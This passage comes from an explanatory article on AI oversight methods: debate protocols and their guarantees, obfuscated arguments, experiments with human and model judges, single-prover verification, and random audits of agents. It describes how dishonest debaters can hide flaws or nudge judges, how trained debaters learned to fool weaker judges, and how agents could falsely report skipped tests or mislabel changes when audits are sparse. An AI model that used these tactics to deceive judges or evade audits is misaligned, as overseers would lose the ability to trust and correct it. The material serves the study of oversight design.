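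r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

| K | Answers needed for one disputed step | Working years at a minute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 million | 166 |
| 2 | 79.6 million | 663 |
| 10 | 1.99 billion | 16,600 |

(A working year here is 2,000 hours.)

The number is so large because the judge has to estimate a share of the population to within 1/(8d), which is 0.08 percentage points when K = 1. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Making that margin 36 times smaller takes about 36² times as many people, or about 1.3 million people. The proof uses a conservative formula, which gives a larger number.

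Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. An overseer who wanted 95% could repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, but might need about 65 repetitions.

So "constant" means that a procedure with a trillion steps needs no more human judgements than one with a billion, though the number can still be large. Settling a dispute this way takes fewer judgements than asking one person about every step only if the procedure has more than about 20 million steps, and that threshold rises with K².

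An overseer could do better than these figures. The judge consults nobody unless Bob objects, and well-trained debaters might rarely disagree. A standard formula that bounds sampling error more tightly would cut the 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people would decide only a few debates. The guarantee would then depend on the predictions.

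The mathematics looks secure, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the main theorem in Lean. They advise readers to trust the Lean version's constants where they differ from the paper's. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of queries, but not the other computing resources the protocol uses.

Holland and colleagues point out a different weakness, which is that debaters still have some freedom in how they reach a correct verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can win honestly while choosing evidence that hints at poor maintenance.

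In the noisy protocol, she can do this by nudging each estimate by less than 1/(16d), or about 0.04 percentage points when K = 1. Nudges this small have almost no effect on who wins, but the information they carry builds up with the number of steps. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a consistent drift across many steps as well as to one bad estimate. This makes persistent nudging easier to catch but gives the judge more to check.

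### Experiments with real judges

Irving and colleagues reported a small experiment in 2018 in which the judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, which made the judge's task much easier than following an argument in words.

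The next experiments used written arguments, with mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer, but the debaters there could read a passage that the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything, the advantage shrank or disappeared. This suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from helping the judge reason about it.

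*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested two model judges, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, on claims about Covid and climate change. The judges' accuracy improved more with a consultant who was right than with a debate, but it fell sharply with a consultant who was wrong. Debate was safer because an overseer does not know in advance whether the consultant is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two claims before and after the debate, so the study compares each judge's final choice with the same judge's unaided choice.

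| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 points |

The gain for people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, since the human judges started below the 50% that guessing would achieve. They did so because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. After the debate, the judges chose the right claim 57.6% of the time. With 507 people spread over five experiments, the margin of error on that figure is about ten points, so they may have done little better than guessing.

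On questions about related points that the debate had not covered, the judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the change was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant either. The best human result came from combining several judges' votes with different weights, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining model judges significantly improved on their starting accuracy.

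In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied programming problems and the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, both of which have answers that a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also did this after hearing only the proposer.

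The judges were scored by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
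| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |

Of the five changes, only the three large gains are statistically significant. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the first pair, to 7.3 points, so the size of the effect depends on details of the set-up. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 points, without making the judge much more likely to reject correct ones. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because wrong answers that pass can displace correct ones.

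Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic joined. It tended to recount the disagreement when it could have tested the critic's claim. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. An overseer can test both conditions before relying on a debate, at least on tasks with known answers.

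They also found that one critique gave the judge nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits the theory quite well, because a good critique of a program often identifies one input on which the program fails, and the judge can check that input without following the rest of the argument. In Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology, the judges had nothing so easy to check and had to decide which of two accounts was more believable.

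These experiments used existing models without training them to debate, so the debaters had not learned to exploit their judges. According to Carro and colleagues, other researchers have begun to test whether training changes this. In one 2026 study, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. In another, models trained by debate exploited the reward less than models trained by a standard method in which a model scores the answers.

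## Which claims cannot be checked by sampling their parts

A judge can easily check a single input on which a critic says a program fails, but the critic first has to find that input. Doubly-efficient debate makes this manageable by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that people could judge, which is often unrealistic for large tasks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form of a computation may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI can judge is short. The debaters would then have to write out only the parts in dispute, as Alice did when she divided her count of primes, and this works only if Bob can tell which part to challenge.

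### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an example about prime numbers to explain how checking a claim by sampling its parts can fail. Suppose Alice claims that a number x is prime, but it is the product of two different 1000-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly discover that she is wrong, because some fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For instance, if 15 were prime, dividing 2^14 by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5.

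Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factorise x to find out which, and that is practically impossible. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and so on. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that does not divide x, so Alice wins.

The judge can't prevent this by ruling against anyone whose argument is too complicated to check. If x really were prime, an honest Alice might offer the same ten ranges, and a dishonest Bob could insist that there was an error somewhere that he couldn't find. The judge would see the same debate in both cases. (For this question she could run the fast test herself, but most questions have no such test.)

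An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument divided into sub-claims so that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in any reasonable time, even if he knows there is one. Barnes and Christiano reported the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after trials in which people, including researchers and contractors, acted as debaters and judges. They fixed several other weaknesses in the debate rules. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and decide what it meant only after hearing the reply, and they prevented this with a form of cross-examination. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which they found a dishonest debater could often construct.

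Barnes and Christiano thought this might be an important limit on both debate and *amplification*, a related proposal where a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose naturally in the trials, which suggests that debaters trained to win may come to use it too. That is plausible, but trials with people can't show how often trained models would do it.

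### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into q sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
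3. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and says which.
4. The debaters divide that sub-claim in the same way, and continue for d rounds. In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates disagree with his previous one in the direction she predicted. She loses points if they disagree in the other direction.
5. A person judges the last sub-claim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and whether she predicted the direction of his error.

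In the example, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the ten claims is false. Suppose neither debater knows which range contains the factor, so Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice must then find a claim where 10% is badly wrong. She will probably pick a range without a factor, where the true figure is 0% and Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and neither debater knows more than before, Bob will be off by at most one point in the next round. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's errors, so it almost disappears.

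If neither side can find the flaw, Bob wins here, whereas Alice would win in ordinary debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely, and ask for tests of those parts. Alice then has to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts each test individually.

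### Stability, and an error in its definition

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic. Suppose x is prime and Alice says so. Bob replies that x is not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. His conclusion is completely wrong, yet each of his ten estimates is only ten percentage points from the truth. Alice can point out one of these small errors, but she gains little by doing so.

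To protect an honest Alice, the protocol needs her argument to be *stable*. A division into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the overall conclusion has at most a probability

ρ × δ

of being wrong, however the errors are coordinated. The argument about x needs all ten claims to be true. Bob's estimates make each one wrong with probability 10% and the conclusion wrong with probability 100%, so ρ is 10. If the argument had 1,000 parts that all had to be true, ρ would be 1,000.

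The first preprint, from 2025, incorrectly defined stability using *conditional* probabilities (the chance that a sub-claim is wrong given how others turned out), which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses *marginal* probabilities (the chance that each sub-claim is wrong when considered alone).

Each of Bob's marginal errors is 10%. But once nine ranges turn out to contain no factor, his estimates imply that the tenth certainly does, which is a conditional error of 100%. A rule that covered only small conditional errors would therefore miss his tactic. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake. According to the acknowledgements, Lean also rejected Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

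### What prover-estimator debate gives up

With the corrected definition, an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and whose argument is ρ-stable earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Against a suitable Bob, the average reward of any Alice is at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by computing more. False answers therefore lower her average reward, even when nobody can locate the flaws in them.

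With this protection, Alice sometimes loses even when her argument is correct. If she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward applies even if her argument is unstable. But the protection excludes most mathematical proofs, because a single false step can ruin the result. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

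The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still win with a false answer to a particular one. Bob has to keep adapting to Alice because his winning strategy depends on hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

The computation Bob needs is a more serious practical concern. It is comparable to Alice's, as the paper describes it, only when each claim has a few sub-claims. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. The bound also grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4,096, so η must be even smaller. These are upper limits, and Bob may need much less in practice.

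The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob. It constructs his strategy through a series of corrections that each require the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure. The proof establishes that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training would find him.

### Sixty-six papers out of ninety-nine

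In October 2026 Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the social-science agent, published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. In it, without estimating any probabilities, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her sub-claims at random.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the overall claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that she has described wrongly. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she has named, and his chance of picking a wrong one is at least

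(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know beforehand which papers are bad. If he can have papers checked one after another, he has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one in eleven random picks.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that only 50 support the claim. One false description would change the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of catching her.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim (of 99) | Fewest she must have described wrongly if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
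|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

Li and colleagues deal with this by letting Bob object to any argument whose sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit. If the calculation confirms his objection, Alice loses immediately. They think this is reasonable because people should distrust an argument that relies on imprecise human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong.

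Sampling works well for errors that occur together. If a faulty dataset has spoiled twenty papers, Bob is more likely to pick a spoiled one than if it had spoiled only one. But sampling doesn't help if the person who examines the chosen paper doesn't recognise the fault. The rule for combining the papers' results also has to be right. Going with the majority, for example, gives the wrong answer when most of the papers are mistaken.

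### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure that Li and colleagues use is *fractional block sensitivity*, which gives the same number as ρ in the corrected definition of stability. For a given argument, a *sensitive block* is any set of sub-claims whose answers would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. To calculate the sensitivity, give each sub-claim i a weight t(i) of zero or more, so that

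the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that gives every block a weight of at least 1. If Bob picks each sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ, where t(i) is its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking from any given block.

When Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, reversing any 17 of those 66 answers changes the majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 is enough, because any 17 of them then add up to 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she says that 50 do, reversing any one of those answers changes the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. For a claim that needs all 99 parts to be true, the total is 99.

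The weights needn't be equal. Suppose Alice's claim requires a majority of the papers and also requires one particular dataset to be genuine. The dataset is a block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1, which raises the total to about 4.9. Bob should therefore check the dataset about 20% of the time. If he treated it like any of the 66 papers, he would check it only 1.5% of the time, and Alice could safely invent it.

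A real argument usually has several levels, since each paper makes claims that need support too. The protocol continues with the sub-claim that Bob picks until, after d levels, it reaches a question that a person can answer directly. The proof that this works is short:

1. Suppose Alice's current claim is false, but it follows from the answers she gives to its sub-claims.
2. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block.
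3. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.
4. The same applies at the next level, so after d levels he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a question that Alice has answered wrongly.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. A full check of five levels, with each claim divided into 99 sub-claims, would take 99^5 questions, or about 9.5 billion. If each claim were true only when all 99 of its sub-claims were true, ρ would be 99 and sampling would save nothing.

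Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and an honest Bob will almost certainly expose a false claim if the debate is repeated enough times. Neither has to adapt to the other's strategy.

The overseer still has to choose the limit on ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers, so she loses if she honestly reports that 60 support a true claim. A limit of 6 would let her win with 60, but Bob's chance per debate could then be as low as 1 in 7,776.

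Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if asking questions is its only source of information about human judgement. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the entire argument and may ask m questions. However the checker chooses its questions, there is some pattern of errors that it is unlikely to find. If the best available division has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, the checker's chance of accepting a false claim with such errors is within m/ρ^d of its chance of accepting a true one. In the example, the two chances differ by less than ten percentage points when the checker asks 100 questions. To be right 95% of the time on both true and false claims, it needs at least 922 questions, close to the 1,024 in the protocol's guarantee.

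The bound applies when all the questions at the lowest level are different. To avoid it, a protocol would need to use information about how people form their judgements, as well as their answers.

### How much work falls on people

Each debate that reaches the lowest level ends with one question to a person, but one debate is rarely enough to catch a false claim. If each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it, the overseer needs about 3,070 debates for a 95% chance of success. If a person answers the last question in every debate and takes a minute each time, the answers take about 51 hours in total.

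The debaters do far more. In one debate, Alice divides five claims and answers 99 sub-claims each time, for a total of 495 answers, or about 1.5 million over 3,070 debates. Bob has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the weights for each division, but he never has to decide whether a sub-claim is true.

| Method, for five levels with 99 sub-claims each | Human answers | Work for the debaters |
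|---|---|---|
| People check everything at the lowest level | 9.5 billion | None |
| The protocol by Li and colleagues, with ρ = 4 | About 3,070 | About 1.5 million answers from Alice |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | Billions of steps |

Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human work to one query, but the debaters then have to work through the whole argument. Their own protocol requires more human work but much less work from the machines.

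The lower bound treats Bob and the judge as one, so it doesn't determine who has to answer the thousand or so questions. If Bob could predict what people would say, he could search for a wrong answer himself and take only that question to a person. This would remove almost all the human work, but Bob would miss any error he failed to predict. The figures also depend on each question having one fixed human answer. When people disagree, each question has to be put to several of them.

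### Proofs with only one prover

Debate needs two models of similar ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that overseers can rely on having such a pair, and in July 2026 they asked whether a verifier could work with a single prover.

A verifier working with a single prover cannot, in general, check a claim by sampling its parts if the claim depends on human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that not every computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement, has an efficient interactive proof. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve of all 1,000 clauses, and their verdict on one clause reveals nothing about the others. A dishonest prover can hide one bad clause anywhere, so the verifier has to ask people about nearly all of them. In a debate, the opposing debater could point to the bad clause,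 but a lone prover who wants the contract accepted has no reason to.

Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. The first is for *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers are wrong. Their most efficient method works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the task and lists every question to a human that the result depends on, with the answer.
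2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change an entry later without detection.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic technique, that the answers on the list lead to the result it claims.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a person each of those questions.

The result is still correct if no more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. If more are wrong, the verifier has at most a 14% chance of missing all of them. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 human answers, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. Running the procedure twice reduces the 14% to about 2%.

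The second exception is for *low-degree oracles*. An oracle is a black box that the computation consults, and it has low degree if a polynomial with no very high powers describes all its answers. The prover encodes its list of the oracle's answers as a polynomial too. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the verifier compares the prover's polynomial with the oracle's at one point chosen at random from a billion, a false list has at most a one in ten million chance of passing, so one query is enough.

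| Kind of computation | Queries to people or a database | Who the protection works against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with no question depending on an earlier answer | About 1/ε | Any prover |
| Robust, with k levels of questions that depend on earlier answers | About k/ε | Any prover |
| Robust, with cryptography | About 1/ε | A prover that cannot break the cryptography |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | A prover that cannot break the cryptography |

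(The first two counts leave out factors that grow slowly with the size of the task or the certainty required.)

The result for robust computations is more useful for human oversight. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer they give would not mean much. An overseer may be able to make a task robust by asking each question in several ways or putting it to several people.

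To use one query instead of 200, the verifier must be able to ask about a random point on the polynomial, which is usually not one of the original questions. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on all the entries, so someone still has to compute it from them. For human judgement, it is unclear what the question at such a point would be. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

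Their definition of robustness is also stricter than low fractional block sensitivity. In the example with one crucial dataset, a single wrong answer can overturn the conclusion, so the computation is hardly robust. Bob can still check it efficiently because he knows to check the dataset more often. But Li and colleagues assume an honest Bob, while Chen and colleagues need only a verifier who picks at random.

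Both exceptions require the verifier to have a description of the whole computation, even though she is too weak to carry it out. This excludes tasks that people don't know how to do, which Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem. They have not yet tested their protocols in practice or established which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

### A correct verdict can still mislead

All these protocols aim at a correct verdict on one question. As the unsafe bridge example showed, a debater can win honestly and still lead the judge towards a second conclusion, such as that neglect caused the damage.

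In their September 2026 paper, Holland and colleagues measure how much the judge could learn about the hidden second hypothesis from what she sees in the debate. If Alice nudges each of her T estimates by Δ, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until the judge could infer a substantial part of that hypothesis. A nudge of 0.04 percentage points (1/2,400) hardly affects who wins when K = 1, and at that size Δ² × T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so a short debate would convey very little this way.

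By Holland and colleagues' formula, 256 steps are enough to detect a nudge of that size if Bob may object to a consistent drift. An Alice who keeps nudging by that amount then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of debates. The judge has to check all 256 steps, and the guarantee covers only steady nudges in one direction.

Alice does not need millions of steps if she can choose which facts to mention. Holland and colleagues' example about searching a list also works for the bridge. Suppose forty beams have cracked, and the judge wants examples to confirm that the bridge is unsafe. Thirty of the cracked beams are on the north side if neglect caused the damage, but only ten are if something else did.

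The judge considers the two causes equally likely and assumes that Alice picks her examples at random. Alice names three beams, all on the north side. Under these assumptions, the judge should now be about 97% confident that neglect was the cause. But Alice could have named three northern beams whichever the cause, because there are at least ten on that side.

Holland and colleagues measured the information in the transcript and did not test what real judges believe. A judge might ignore where the beams are, or might suspect that Alice had selected them. But checking Alice's examples would not expose her, because all three beams are cracked. The judge would have to choose the beams herself or ask for the complete list of forty.

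## Random audits: how often, how severe, and who must commit

If the judge picks cracked beams at random from the complete list, Alice no longer controls which ones the judge sees. An overseer with far more claims than she can check can also choose which to check at random, and penalise the agent for any cheating she finds. She may catch very little of it, but the agent is still better off not cheating if the expected penalty is larger than the gain.

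### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can gain g by claiming to have run tests that it skipped. The overseer audits a share p of its claims, an audit exposes this kind of cheating with probability d, and the agent then loses L. On average, cheating costs the agent p × d × L, so it is unprofitable when

p × d × L ≥ g

If the overseer can audit only 1.6% of claims, as in the earlier example, the penalty must be at least 62.5 times the gain from cheating, even if every audit is perfect. If audits catch only half of the cheating they examine, the penalty must be at least 125 times the gain. (Both figures fall by one if an agent who is caught also forfeits the gain.) False accusations raise the required penalty further because honest agents also risk being punished. If audits catch 50% of cheating but also condemn 10% of honest work, being honest lowers an audited agent's chance of punishment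 by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least about 156 times the gain.

The length of an audit affects both p and d. This table uses the earlier company's review time, with invented detection rates.

| Time per audit | Share audited | Cheating that an audit finds | p × d | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9.6% | 5% | 0.48% | 208 times the gain |
| 30 minutes | 1.6% | 50% | 0.80% | 125 times the gain |
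| 2 hours | 0.4% | 90% | 0.36% | 278 times the gain |

The two-hour audit is the most thorough but deters the least. For deterrence, the overseer should choose the audit length that finds the most cheating per hour of review. The overseer also has to use the detection rate for the kind of cheating the agent would choose. If audits never cover configuration files, no penalty can deter the agent from hiding a fault there.

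An overseer has several chances to find a fault that stays in place. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 data controls each year and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in each control she inspects. Her chance of finding a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32% in one year and 69% over three. Perfect detection would raise the yearly chance to 40%, but so would inspecting ten controls instead of eight. The paper favours better detection or better targeting over more auditors, but the choice between better detection and more inspections depends on which costs less.

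The condition also seems to favour very rare audits with very large penalties, since auditing a tenth as often with ten times the penalty deters equally well and costs less. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves a related result for a client who pays an AI agent and commits to inspecting a random share of its work, such as 10% of the code modules that pass a first evaluation. She can always save money by inspecting a smaller share and paying proportionally more for inspected work, so no share is best unless there is a limit on how much she can pay.

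### Becker and Townsend

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker. In a 1968 article, Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment.

Other economists studied people who have private information and may misreport it. In *costly state verification*, the person who receives a report can learn the truth only by paying for an investigation. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, credit Robert Townsend with the founding paper, from 1979. The textbook case is a lender who can't see how much a borrower's business has earned. With an ordinary debt contract, the lender investigates only if the borrower says she can't repay in full.

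The lender saves money by checking only the report that a dishonest borrower would want to make. An overseer can likewise concentrate audits on claims that benefit the agent. For example, a claim that all the tests passed needs audits because it earns approval, while an admission that some failed usually doesn't need them unless the agent would gain by seeming less capable than it is.

### A fixed budget and a crowd of claims

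How often an overseer audits a claim can depend on how many other agents are cheating. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an overseer with a limited number of audits and many agents reporting at once. One of their examples is a US benefits programme that is open to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can't verify every application.

In a small numerical example, half of the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. An agent who falsely claims the higher payment keeps it but pays a penalty of 4 if audited. If the overseer audits a share p of the higher claims, lying earns 2 − 4p on average and honesty earns 1, so lying earns more when p is below 25%. Das and colleagues give each audit a cost of 1 and calculate the overseer's net benefit. It jumps from about 0.25 per agent just below 25%, where every agent with the lower entitlement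 lies, to nearly 1.9 just above 25%, where none of them does.

Suppose there are 1,000 such agents, and the overseer has a fixed number of audits and uses them all on the higher claims. If everyone is honest, there are 500 higher claims. If everyone who could lie does, there are 1,000, so the same number of audits covers half as large a share of them.

| Audits available | Share audited if all are honest | Share audited if all claim the higher payment | Possible outcomes |
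|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10% | Lying |
| 200 | 40% | 20% | Honesty or lying |
| 300 | 60% | 30% | Honesty |

With 200 audits, an agent surrounded by honest agents does best to be honest, and one surrounded by liars does best to lie. Das and colleagues assume that the agents will settle on whichever outcome is worst for the overseer. To rule out universal lying, she needs more than

n × (top payment − next payment) / (penalty for falsely claiming the top)

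audits, where n is the number of agents. Here that is 1,000 × (2 − 1)/4 = 250. With a budget at or below this threshold, everyone claiming the top payment is a stable outcome however she divides her audits.

Suppose a company lets its AI agents' changes skip review if the agents label them harmless, and 10,000 of the 100,000 changes they make each day really are harmless. While the agents are honest, 1,600 audits a day cover 16% of the labels, and a penalty of 6.25 times the gain from a false label is enough to deter one. If the agents label everything harmless, the same audits cover only 1.6%, and the penalty must be 62.5 times the gain. This could realistically happen if the agents are copies of one model, because a change in training can alter all of them at once.

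Das and colleagues also show that the best policy sometimes allows some lying, when stopping it would do more harm than the lies do. They assume that an audit always reveals the truth and leave noisy audits to later work. They also assume that the overseer can commit to her audit policy before the agents choose what to report.

### When auditing stops being worthwhile

Commitment matters because, if the threat of an audit has stopped all cheating, audits find nothing and the overseer could save money by skipping them. An agent that expects her to skip them can safely cheat. Economists call this situation the *inspection game*.

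In the following example, the agent gains 1 point by cheating and loses 10 if an audit exposes it. The overseer loses 1 point when she audits, but the audit lets her repair any fault in time. She loses 5 points if cheating goes undetected.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | Agent 0, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |
| Agent cheats | Agent −9, overseer −1 | Agent +1, overseer −5 |

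None of the four cells is stable. If the agent is honest, the overseer prefers not to audit. If she doesn't audit, the agent prefers to cheat, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and then the agent prefers to be honest. The only equilibrium is one where both sides act partly at random:

1. If the overseer audits with probability p, cheating earns the agent 1 − 10p on average. This equals the 0 from honesty when p = 10%.
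2. If the agent cheats with probability x, skipping an audit costs the overseer 5x on average. This equals the cost of an audit when x = 20%.

So the agent cheats on 20% of jobs and the overseer audits 10%. Cheating goes undetected on 18% of jobs, and the overseer loses 1 point per job on average.

The 20% cheating rate depends only on the overseer's own costs, so doubling the penalty to 20 points would not reduce it. She would need to audit only 5% of jobs to keep the agent indifferent, and the share of jobs with undetected cheating would rise to 19%. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this effect in a 1990 article titled "Penalty has no impact on crime".

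If the overseer could commit to auditing 11% of jobs, the agent would never cheat, and she would lose only 0.11 points per job. With commitment, a larger penalty also helps her, because she can deter all cheating with fewer audits. But she has to keep auditing at the promised rate even when every audit comes back clean and skipping the next one would save her a point.

Agarwal and colleagues apply the same game to a model that answers questions and a second model that decides whether to audit it. They point out that learning doesn't generally bring the two models to the equilibrium. When the first model cheats less, auditing becomes less rewarding, so the second model audits less. Cheating then becomes more rewarding, and the rates of cheating and auditing can keep rising and falling.

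### Independent auditors, bounties and planted errors

An overseer can delegate auditing to someone who doesn't benefit from skipping it. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee made this case for income tax in their 1989 paper "Delegation as Commitment". A company could give a separate office a fixed number of hours that the office can use only for audits, so that skipping one saves nothing. The law can also require audits, as India's data-protection rules do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, organisations classed as significant holders of personal data must have an independent audit every year. These arrangements determine how often audits happen, but not how carefully the auditor checks.

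Another option is to pay the auditor for each fault found. In the example, the overseer audits to avoid a loss of 5 points. If the overseer hires an auditor who bears the cost of each audit and earns 5 points per fault, the auditor will also stop once cheating falls below 20%. A reward of 20 would cut cheating to 5% and a reward of 100 to 1%, but no finite reward would eliminate it, because the auditor earns nothing when there is nothing to find. Penalties for fruitless audits increase cheating. By the formula in Agarwal and colleagues' model, charging the auditor 1 extra point for each audit of honest work would raise cheating from 20% to 33%.

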